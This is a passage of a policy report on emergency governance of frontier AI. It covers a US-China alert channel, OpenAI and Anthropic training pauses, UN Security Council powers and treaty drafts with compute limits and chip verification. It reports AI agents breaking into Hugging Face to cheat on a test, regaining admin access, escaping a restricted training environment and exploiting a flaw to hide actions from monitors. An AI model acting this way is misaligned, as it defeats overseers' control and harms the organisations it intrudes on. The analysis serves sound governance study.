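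Bessent's speech added some detail to the September agreement. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping them subject to human judgement. He also expected the Trump-Xi meeting in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit of 18 and 19 November, to advance the dialogue. On the eve of the summit, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel, which thresholds would trigger an alert and what would happen after one, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

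In Bessent's account, each government should be able to send the other a warning, but nothing would bind either to do so. Bilateral channels can be stricter. A 1971 agreement obliged the US and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. A voluntary channel still has some value, because in a crisis an official who knows which number to call can at least deny that an attack was deliberate. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese bank from an American data centre, it would look much like American espionage, and a denial within the hour might prevent retaliation.

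The channel also excludes most of the world, so countries such as Barbados and France would have to rely on one of the two governments to pass the warning on.

### What the companies meant by a pause

No government ordered a training pause after the July attack. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily paused some of their work, which shows how much a "pause" can exclude.

Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that let them run code or use tools that might reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company restored a limited, safer way of running code fairly soon, then went through the remaining projects one at a time. It treated the model behind the attack more severely. By 23 July it had shut down work on that family of models and locked away the weights.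 On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model, and on 29 July it shut down another copy it had overlooked.

On top of this, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and this was the pause that made headlines. Reinforcement learning is a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, describing it as already completed. Other training, most research and every product continued. OpenAI told readers of its newsletter that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

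Two further restrictions had less definite end conditions. Many projects involving Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, had to wait until the company had moved them to better-protected systems. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour. It required more evidence of alignment, meaning evidence that the model does what its developers intend, before restarting the run, but its August announcement set no score or threshold that an outsider could have checked. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, ten days after the announcement, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

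In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reported that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Anthropic's summer pause was based on the danger of the setting, whereas OpenAI's two-week pause was based on the model's commercial purpose. Anthropic's approach seems better for an emergency, because the model that did most of the damage in July was never going to be released, and a pause limited to models intended for release would not have covered it.

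OpenAI's second pause was broader and shorter. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access from a restricted training environment. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, along with testing and any use in which they could operate tools. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

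The condition for restarting was much more concrete this time. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. The company fixed these flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and then restarted. It concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so there could still be routes that are harder to exploit.

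TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported in its headline that the kill switch had failed. A kill switch that exists but fails when needed would arguably satisfy the Paris Declaration, which OpenAI signed six weeks later.

METR and Redwood came closest to being able to check any of this. Each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI accompanied the researchers on site and lent them devices that never left the building. They found several new flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI later told them that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI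 received 61 pages from the review, while the public received a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact.

This was a serious review, and more than most companies have allowed. But the two researchers examined a monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July. Their task did not include confirming that a training run had stopped, and they had left long before the September pause. For that pause, the public had only OpenAI's own statements, and the company did not announce the 1 October restart until 23 October. If a restart can go unannounced for three weeks, a false claim to have paused could probably go unnoticed for as long.

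OpenAI had good reasons to be honest, since its own systems were at risk. A company that paused only because an international body had asked would have weaker reasons. It could also meet the wording of the request while changing little. If OpenAI had been asked on 21 July to "pause training", it could truthfully have offered its two-week halt to one kind of training for one group of models as compliance.

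A useful recommendation would therefore have to name the kind of computation, the models and the exceptions. OpenAI's internal rule is a decent template. When its new monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This solves, on a small scale, the problem that Truby raises about acting on suspicion, because the teams are expected to stop when they are uncertain, and to stop only one activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers.

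By November OpenAI had made some of its emergency measures permanent. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) committed the company to training frontier models without live internet access and to a safety review before each new stage of a model's development. An internal advisory group may review these decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but neither body answers to a government.

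### A declaration on 21 July 2026

Imagine that an AI body with the WHO's powers to declare and recommend had existed on 21 July, the day OpenAI announced its responsibility.

It is doubtful that the attack would have qualified as an international emergency. It would have failed Truby's capacity test, since Hugging Face had coped by itself, largely with its own AI tools. The result is less clear under the WHO's looser test of risk to other states. The best argument for declaring an emergency would have been that, on 21 July, nobody outside OpenAI could know how many other organisations the agents had reached, or whether another company's models were about to do the same.

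Four recommendations would have fitted the facts.

1. OpenAI should stop all training and use of the models involved in the attack, except the safeguarded public version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and preserve the weights and logs. The request would go through the US government and last 30 days, with renewal if needed. The body would lift it once outside investigators had confirmed that OpenAI had accounted for every copy and that the research model could no longer break out of a sealed replica of the test.
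2. Every developer of frontier models should suspend training and testing in which a model can run code, unless the systems involved have no route to the live internet. The body would address this to the companies through their home governments and review it after 14 days. Each developer could resume when an independent team, using the strongest available agents, had tried to break out and failed.
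3. OpenAI and Hugging Face should share the technical traces of the attack with other developers within 24 hours, and OpenAI should warn every organisation whose accounts or systems its agents had used. This would last until OpenAI had finished reviewing its agents' past activity and an outside reviewer had checked a sample.
4. Governments should not block OpenAI's services or restrict chip exports because of this incident. The advice would lapse after three months, or at once if evidence appeared that the public version of a model had behaved in the same way.

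The first request would have changed little, because OpenAI did almost the same thing on its own within eight days. An outside request might have made this happen sooner and perhaps led to a more thorough search for the copy that turned up on 29 July, but OpenAI described that copy as little used. The request would also have been too narrow, because on 19 July agents running on a different internal model found access that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of the same internal service.

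The second might have prevented the September escape, which makes it the most valuable of the four. OpenAI later adopted the same rule, and its break-out trials in late September found flaws that had presumably been there in August. A strong reason to doubt that the rule would have worked is that OpenAI had already spent its August pause hardening these environments and attacking them with its own testers, and a model still got out on 20 September. A trial that finds no way out shows only that one team failed on one occasion. An independent team would have helped somewhat, but 14 days is very little time to find enough people for every frontier developer, and companies worry that outside evaluators will pass their secrets to rivals.

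It would also have placed the greatest burden on companies that had done nothing wrong. Beijing would have passed on a request for a Chinese developer to interrupt its work because of an American accident. The developer would probably not have agreed without proof that OpenAI had stopped first, which no outsider could have supplied.

The third would have helped the people the agents had affected. OpenAI eventually warned more than 100 organisations, but an earlier warning lets an organisation replace stolen keys before anyone else uses them. It takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to stop working. It would have helped even more on 16 July, when Hugging Face held evidence that only OpenAI could recognise.

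The fourth would have been sound advice given what was known, since the model mainly responsible was not on sale and the agents had run without the safeguards in customers' versions. It is doubtful that it would have restrained anyone, given the experience with travel bans in 2020, but it would at least have given other governments a published standard for judging a ban.

None of the four could have prevented the July attack, which had ended eight days earlier. OpenAI might have prevented it by not restarting testing on 7 July, two days after it found its agents in control of an internal service. A confidential notice on 5 July and a follow-up call to ask whether the agents had also been online might have delayed the restart. If OpenAI had wanted to go ahead anyway, only an authority with the power to order a halt could have stopped it.

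## What the United Nations could order or ask

The UN Security Council is the only international body that could order, rather than request, a stop to AI testing or training. It has fifteen members, and the five permanent ones (China, France, Russia, the UK and the US) can each veto its decisions. Its legal powers are probably broad enough to impose a training pause or require the reporting of AI incidents. It has never used them on AI, and the US could veto any attempt to do so.

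### From a finding to an order

Before issuing a binding order, the Security Council normally determines under Article 39 of the United Nations Charter that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*, a guide to the Council's practice, describes this step as necessary before any enforcement measure. An Article 39 finding is the closest equivalent in existing law to a declaration of an AI emergency. Like a WHO declaration, it does not by itself oblige anyone to do anything.

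The Charter does not define a threat to the peace. Deciding whether one exists is a political rather than strictly legal judgment, and threats need not involve armed force, according to *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council. Members who wanted a duty to report AI incidents could cite past incidents. For example, Australia's prime minister disclosed on 23 September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A training pause would need a more speculative finding, because the danger would lie in what an unfinished model might do later. Most of the people able to judge that would work for the model's developer.

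Article 40 of the UN Charter suits a pause well because it lets the Security Council call on the parties concerned to comply with provisional measures, which keep a situation from getting worse while members decide what else to do. These measures don't change the parties' legal positions, so the Council could ask a developer to halt a training run and preserve the logs without implying that it had done anything wrong.

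Lawyers disagree about whether such a call is binding. A book chapter, *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force*, sets out both readings. Article 39 mentions Articles 41 and 42 but not Article 40, which may suggest that provisional measures are only advisory. But the International Court of Justice has indicated that the words "calls upon" can express a binding decision. The Council can avoid most of the doubt by using clearer wording.

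The closest precedent for a training pause is probably Security Council resolution 1696 of July 2006. Under Article 40 of the UN Charter, the Council demanded that Iran suspend all uranium enrichment, including research and development, with the International Atomic Energy Agency verifying the halt. Iran had a month to comply and refused. In December the Council imposed sanctions under Article 41, but Iran kept enriching. For an AI pause, the Council would have no inspectors who already knew the sites, and the country concerned might well have a veto.

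Article 41 covers measures short of armed force. Its examples include cutting economic relations and interrupting "means of communication", and Security Council Report notes that lawyers have cited this wording as support for measures affecting digital networks. The list is not exhaustive, so the Council could require every state to bar companies on its territory for 90 days from training runs above a certain size, or to pass on reports of serious incidents within 24 hours. It could also act against a company indirectly, by requiring all states to freeze the company's assets and stop trading with it. That might work against a firm in a small country that kept running a stolen model.

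Under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, member states agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The US could not lawfully refuse on the ground that a data centre in Texas is a domestic matter, because Article 2(7), which protects domestic matters, makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII. But the US government would still need a power in domestic law to stop the company. A 1945 statute, the United Nations Participation Act, lets the president carry out Council decisions by restricting economic relations and communications. It was written mainly for dealings with foreign countries and their nationals, so it would be an awkward basis for stopping an American company from training a model at home. The government might need another power even if it had voted for the pause. A reporting duty would raise the same difficulty in every country that has no law requiring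 developers to report to the government.

Under Article 27, which creates the veto, a substantive decision needs nine of fifteen votes and no permanent member voting against, although an abstention does not block it. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not when it votes under Chapter VII, so the US could veto an order to halt training at OpenAI. It could not veto a procedural vote, so nine members could put an AI incident on the agenda over its objection and ask questions in public. A reporting duty has a somewhat better chance than a pause, since the US and China have already agreed to set up their own incident channel.

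### Telling every state what laws to have

Most Council orders deal with a particular country or conflict. In resolutions 1373 and 1540, the Council instead imposed general duties on all states.

The Security Council adopted resolution 1373 seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The resolution required all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them refuge. It also required them to take steps to prevent attacks, including by exchanging information to give other states early warning. It called on states to share operational details faster but did not require it. Governments had 90 days to report to a new committee on what they had done.

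An AI order could follow this model closely. It could require each state to make developers on its territory report serious incidents, and to warn other countries that might be affected, but only recommend exchanging attack methods and logs. This would protect trade secrets and keep dangerous details from spreading. It would also leave a gap, because another company needs the logs to recognise its own agents.

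The Security Council did not define terrorism in Resolution 1373, and some governments used the fight against terrorism to justify broad laws against their opponents. If the Council left "serious AI incident" undefined, a government could cite its international duty to justify shutting down a chatbot that produced answers critical of the government.

Resolution 1540, from April 2004, is closer to AI in substance. The Council found that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons was a threat to the peace, and it was especially worried that private groups might acquire them. It obliged every state to outlaw such acquisition and to control related materials, including through border checks and export controls. The danger lay largely in the future and came partly from private actors, as would be the case with an unfinished AI model. "Related materials" includes technology on national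 control lists that could be used to design such a weapon. A government that put an AI model on its list for that reason could argue that resolution 1540 already requires it to control the model.

But the Council was ordering governments to pass laws and build up inspectorates, which takes months or years, and many states still have gaps in their controls on these weapons. Negotiations also took time, as US President George W. Bush had asked for what became resolution 1540 seven months before the vote. The two resolutions are therefore a good model for a permanent duty to report, but not for a pause that has to start this week.

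### Ebola in 2014: a threat to the peace but no order

On 18 September 2014, the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2177, which determined that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security. That finding would have allowed the Council to give orders, but it only made requests. It called on states to lift general travel and border restrictions that isolated the affected countries, and it urged them to follow the WHO's temporary recommendations. It also appealed directly to airlines and shipping companies to keep serving the region.

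Australia, then a Council member, voted in favour. Less than six weeks later, it suspended visa processing for people from the affected countries, and Canada took a similar step within days. The Council is much more powerful than the WHO, but its advice did no more to restrain a government worried about its own border.

An AI resolution of this kind would be the easiest to draft. The Council could find that an incident threatened the peace, recommend that the developer suspend the model, and call on states not to impose excessive measures such as blanket bans on unrelated AI services. As with the appeal to airlines, it could ask cloud companies and chipmakers to keep supplying hospitals and power grids in countries that had no part in the incident. A country that had lost access could then cite something weightier than a technical agency's advice. But it would probably not regain access any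 sooner if the government responsible believed its own security was at stake.

The veto also applies to recommendations, so the US could block a call to lift chip embargoes as easily as an order to pause training. The Ebola resolution passed partly because no permanent member seems to have had much to lose from it.

### Objections to using the Council

Some governments doubt that AI belongs in the Security Council without an armed conflict. According to Security Council Report, Russia has questioned how AI as a general theme relates to the Council's mandate. Liberia's ambassador argued in September 2026 that any technology that affects war-fighting, sovereignty and geopolitical stability is "squarely within the purview of the Council", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). France argued for Council involvement on the grounds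 that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain.

The French argument is stronger because resolution 1540 already treats the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as a threat to the peace. The argument would support action on a model that helps people build a biological weapon. It would give less support for action on AI agents that broke into a company's systems to cheat on a test, unless another government mistook the break-in for an attack by a state.

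The health precedents are also weaker than they seem. In 2014 Liberia and Sierra Leone were still recovering from civil wars, UN peacekeepers were in Liberia, and the Council worried that Ebola could undo the two countries' progress. COVID-19 had no such link to a particular conflict. The Council did not adopt resolution 2532 until July 2020, five months after the WHO's declaration, and it described the pandemic only as "likely to endanger" peace. Much of the delay came from a dispute between the US and China over whether to mention the WHO, and a dispute over whose model had caused an AI emergency could easily last as long.

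Another objection is that the Council's fifteen members should not make law for everyone else. In a 2024 debate on cyber threats, Egypt warned that the Council should not act as "a legislative body that attempts to set norms and rules". India and Pakistan had raised similar concerns about resolution 1540, although Pakistan, then a Council member, voted for it. The objection is much weaker against a 30-day order about one incident, which is ordinary crisis management. It is a good objection to a permanent reporting duty, because 178 states would have had no vote on it.

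Security Council Report suggests a compromise based on the UN's work on small arms. A conference convened by the General Assembly, where every state has a vote, agreed on a general programme in 2001, and the Council has backed parts of it with arms embargoes and sanctions in particular conflicts. For AI, the Assembly could define a serious incident and the Council could use that definition in an emergency. This would answer Egypt's complaint, but it would be slow. The Council adopted its first general resolution on small arms fourteen years after it took up the subject.

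The veto is the hardest objection to answer, because the US and China both hold one and host the leading developers. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, who argues that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and the governments that host them.

Permanent members of the Security Council do accept binding rules, especially rules that mostly restrain others or that they already follow. The US itself pushed for resolutions 1373 and 1540. The US and China might, for instance, agree that every state must protect model weights from theft, or must shut down a stolen model found running on its territory. Such an order would be worth having, but it would place new burdens on countries with no frontier developers without restricting training in the US and China, which is roughly the unfairness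 that worries Egypt.

When a veto blocks the Security Council, the General Assembly can recommend measures in an emergency special session, under a procedure dating from 1950. No member can veto the Assembly's recommendations, but they would not be binding.

### The Council's meetings of September and November 2026

Britain held the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the US held the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). On 23 September 2026, France convened the first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. Speakers included Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face.

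Their requests mostly concerned information and standards, as Xinhua reported in *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared reporting mechanism and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also called for licensing frontier AI. Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reporting, and secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to share information about threats. Amodei proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security, common tests, and ways for states to verify one another's commitments. Delangue suggested requiring companies to share full records of their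 agents' actions, which would have helped his staff in July.

Amodei also wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Resolution 1540 already requires states to outlaw private groups from making such weapons, whatever tools they use, and the Biological Weapons Convention prohibits its member states from making them. A new agreement could still add duties for AI developers, such as testing whether a model gives dangerous help.

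None of these reported proposals was for a binding Council order to stop training. Bengio came closest to the subject when he told ambassadors that the companies could slow down if they chose to. Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make its releases safe, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), but he said managing the risks was bigger than any one company.

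The US ruled out the stronger options. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that rapid progress was "not a reason to pause" development and opposed creating any international body to limit it, as dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reported. He added that a "global regulator" would not secure a prosperous future, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He supported sharing best practices. The US would find it hard to vote for a Council-ordered pause after that speech, though governments do change their minds after a disaster.

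China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He did not offer to let anyone stop a Chinese training run, although his proposal sounds closer to an emergency system. Much of his speech attacked countries that use their technological lead to dominate others, and he plainly meant the US. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wanted rigorous testing and enough access for governments to understand what the companies are doing, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

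On 24 November the Council held an open debate on resolving conflicts in an age of rapid technological change. Guterres repeated his Bridgetown call for a risk management framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Much of his speech dealt with AI in war, disinformation and competition for resources.

Neither meeting appears to have led to a Council resolution on AI. In November, a committee of the General Assembly approved a Russian draft by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). The draft calls for wider access to AI for developing countries, warns against monopolies, and excludes military uses. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December, but even if adopted, it would be a recommendation.

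The Council would also struggle to understand an AI emergency quickly. *Aware but Unwired*, published by New York University's Center on International Cooperation two weeks before the September meeting, identifies several gaps in the Council's readiness. The Council has no structured access to technical expertise on AI risks, it struggles to use its existing mechanisms to establish who is responsible for an incident, and its members have done little to work out when AI could amount to a threat to the peace under Article 39. It also makes little use of AI in its own work and does not consistently consider AI when it discusses particular countries.

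The centre sensibly recommends adapting existing tools, such as regular briefings and expert panels, because the permanent members do not agree enough to create a new body. The Council has since begun to address its lack of expertise through an informal expert group on technology, which first met on 18 November, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). The most useful preparation for an emergency would be for members to agree in advance on a few examples that clarify Article 39, so that they do not argue about the principle during an attack. The US would have reason to resist even this, because an agreed example would make a later veto more embarrassing.

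### The emergency platform

In 2021 Guterres proposed an "emergency platform" for global crises, which he detailed in a March 2023 policy brief. It would be a set of procedures agreed in advance, not a permanent institution. In a large enough crisis, the Secretary-General would consult governments and UN bodies, then convene the states, agencies, companies and experts who could help. They would promise contributions, and the platform would close after a limited period. Guterres's examples of such crises included pandemics and major disruption in cyberspace, which would cover some AI emergencies.

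Governments accepted the idea only in part. In the Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, they endorsed the Secretary-General's role in convening states and coordinating the UN system during "complex global shocks", but they did not establish the platform. They asked him to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response, within existing authorities and in consultation with them, and gave him no power to order states or companies to act.

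The Pact also sets a high threshold for a complex global shock, which must have severe consequences across several sectors for a significant share of countries and of the world's population. The July attack on Hugging Face would have fallen far short of that threshold. An AI failure that stopped card payments on several continents might qualify, but probably only after the damage was clear, which is too late for Truby's purposes.

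Still, a power to convene could save time. On 16 September 2026, Guterres told a journalist that there was no time to properly prepare an AI summit for the following week's gathering of world leaders, according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. The Bridgetown summit met more than two months later. With an agreed list of contacts and a standard agenda, the UN could probably hold a first emergency call within a day. It could then ask developers to check their own agents and governments to explain any bans, though all of them could decline.

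The Secretary-General also has an older power, under Article 99 of the Charter, to bring to the Council's attention any matter he believes may threaten international peace and security. He could use it for an AI emergency without waiting for states to define one. The Council would then have to decide what to do, and its permanent members could still veto any action. Guterres invoked Article 99 over the war in Gaza on 6 December 2023, and two days later the US vetoed a resolution demanding a ceasefire.

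## Treaty drafts that would make a halt to training binding

Any permanent member can veto a Security Council order, so other governments cannot count on the Council to act in an AI emergency. A treaty could avoid the veto because states would have agreed to a binding halt before the danger appeared. Governments have not negotiated such a treaty, but researchers have proposed several versions.

The most complete draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This non-profit expects AI far more capable than humans to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with today's methods. The agreement would stop the training of more capable general-purpose models until developers can make them safe, which might take decades.

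*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty that would let development continue under supervision but allow a network of government AI safety institutes to pause it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), published by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, is a set of recommendations rather than a treaty draft, but it includes an emergency mechanism, the closest thing in any of the three documents to an emergency declaration.

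### Computation limits and a worked example

Both treaty proposals base their limits on the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Computation is a workable substitute because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. Large runs also need thousands of expensive chips, which inspectors can count.

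Their draft prohibits new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros) and further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. The second limit is there because 50 to 100 models had already passed the first by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. Below these limits, new or further training above 10²² FLOP needs permission and monitoring, and anything smaller needs neither. The agency that runs the system could make exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

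Suppose a developer plans to train a new general-purpose model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI used about that much for gpt-oss-120B, which it released in 2025 for anyone to download. The table compares the plan with the limits in the draft and with some of the other thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues collected from earlier proposals and laws.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Source of the threshold | Effect on a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
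|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues, lower limit | Would need permission if the upper limit did not already prohibit it |
| 10²³ | Tolga Bilge's draft treaty | Only a joint international laboratory could carry it out |
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues, upper limit | Prohibited |
| 10²⁴ | A consortium proposed by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil | Only the consortium could carry it out |
| 10²⁵ | The campaign group PauseAI | Below the computation threshold, though PauseAI also considers a model's size and expected abilities |
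| 10²⁵ | The EU's AI Act | Below the size that brings the Act's stricter duties |
| 10²⁶ | President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked | No duty to report it |

The threshold therefore matters as much as the choice of treaty. If states set the conditional treaty's threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP, the run would need audits and could go ahead only if the institutes accepted the risk. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer could start immediately.

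Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the developer would have to cancel a reinforcement learning run of 2 × 10²³ FLOP on an existing model, because that is twice the limit for further training. It could train a small new model with 5 × 10²² FLOP if inspectors agreed. It could run an experiment of 5 × 10²¹ FLOP without permission and keep selling access to its finished models.

The draft applies its limits to each run and does not clearly require anyone to add up successive runs on the same model, so a developer might evade them by splitting a large job into small ones. Inspectors would probably become suspicious if asked to approve fifty runs of 10²³ FLOP in a row, but a final text should still close this gap.

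### Who could stop a run, and for how long

Under the draft agreement, states would prohibit the run in the example when they joined, so nobody would have to decide to stop it later. This is the main advantage of consenting in advance. A single veto in the Security Council can block a decision to stop training, whereas the draft bans large runs unless the members of its governing council agree to allow them, so a veto there would keep the ban in place.

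Those members would initially be the US and China. They would form an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and could admit other members. Each member could veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the system. For a run between the lower and upper limits, the developer would have to show the agency all its training code and data. One American and one Chinese inspector at the site would then have to approve the run in writing. If monitoring later revealed worrying abilities or behaviour, the agency could pause that run, or a whole class of runs, until it considered them safe. The draft sets no maximum length for the pause.

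The US or China could apparently veto this pause order, which makes it weaker than it looks. A Chinese inspector could prevent an American run from starting, but once the run was under way, the US government could block an order to pause it. A developer could not itself appeal. A state could complain about another state's conduct, and would be entitled to an acknowledgement within 36 hours and an explanation within five days. If that failed, it could go to the Executive Council, but the council acts by consensus, so it could not find the US or China in breach without that country's agreement.

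The draft also gives the agency's head a narrow emergency power to immediately change the computation limits, the size of chip cluster that requires monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research when delay would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. After an accident like the one at Hugging Face, the agency's head could lower the upper limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP and stop runs that inspectors had already approved. It is unclear whether the US or China could use its general veto during those 30 days. If so, the power would be of little use against either of them.

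Everything else in the draft is permanent policy. The agreement has no end date, although its members would hold a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues think even a five-year halt might be too short. They suggest lifting the restrictions only after, for instance, researchers have shown for years that they can solve alignment problems.

The conditional treaty would instead give governments a power to use case by case. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and risk management, and the network of institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. In their abstract, Scholefield and colleagues specify who would decide and on what test, but not a voting rule, a deadline, a maximum length for the pause or a way to appeal. Negotiators would have to settle all four before they could call this an emergency power that states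 had really agreed to.

Whatever the voting rule, a developer's home government would probably have the most influence. An auditor needs deep access and a security clearance to study the inner workings of a model. Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that institutes may get both only for models developed in their own country, so institutes elsewhere would have to accept the home institute's results. The US institute would be judging American companies. In March 2025 China had no official national institute, though five Chinese organisations did similar work.

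The conditional treaty's effect would also depend heavily on who has to prove what. If an institute must prove that a model is dangerous, it may rarely pause anything, because a model that answers difficult questions about biology might still be useless to an amateur trying to make a weapon. One researcher they cite, Luca Righetti, suggests seeking evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to show that their models are safe. Their ideal standard includes explaining how a model reaches its conclusions. They admit that nobody can yet meet that standard, so a treaty that insisted on it would amount to a permanent ban.

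The World Internet Conference proposal is meant to create an emergency power. When governments identify a potential catastrophe, they could quickly suspend risky experiments, halt a model's deployment and freeze financial flows, which covers more than a computation limit does. But the proposal describes this mechanism in only one paragraph and one row of a table, and doesn't specify who decides, a voting rule, a time limit or an appeal process.

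Of the three proposals, this one most resembles an emergency declaration, but it is also the furthest from being binding. The paper models it on the WHO's Emergency Committee, which can only give advice. It suggests that a new UN platform could gradually create obligations through international conventions, so the mechanism would bind nobody until states had negotiated and joined a convention.

### Checking that training has stopped

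A government that stops training takes a risk if it cannot tell whether its rival has stopped too. If each side suspects the other of cheating, even a legally binding pause is likely to collapse. OpenAI's unannounced restart in October 2026 showed that ordinary observation would not be enough to tell whether a rival has stopped.

Scher and colleagues would therefore begin with the chips. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would have to find every cluster on its territory with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would then have to make sure the chips were in facilities declared to the agency. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were. States would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified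 its destruction.

The agency would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is feasible because few companies are involved. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine needed to make them. Taiwan's disputed status complicates matters, but Taiwan already lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear facilities even though it is not a party to the main nuclear treaty, and it could do something similar for chips.

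The cut-off of 16 chips follows from the computation limits. Running efficiently, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, two years to perform 10²⁴, and ten years to finish the run in the example. At the same efficiency, 1,000 H100s could finish that run in about two months and 10,000 in about six days.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 of these chips, but are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of under 100 to be quite hard to find. By these estimates, a government might be able to hide a run of this size, though a run a hundred times larger would be much harder to hide.

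Inspectors would need to check how chips are used as well as where they are, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one for customers. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables, which would let a data centre serve customers but make training impractical. They could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If the agency could not check a group of chips well enough, the operator would have to switch them off. Security features built into the chips might allow remote checks, but Scher and colleagues expect these to take another two to five years to develop.

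The draft provides for challenge inspections of suspected secret sites, with access within 24 hours. These also require consensus in the Executive Council, so either the US or China could block one on its own soil. Partly for this reason, each would keep gathering its own intelligence, and the agency would have to share everything it learned with both. States would also have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

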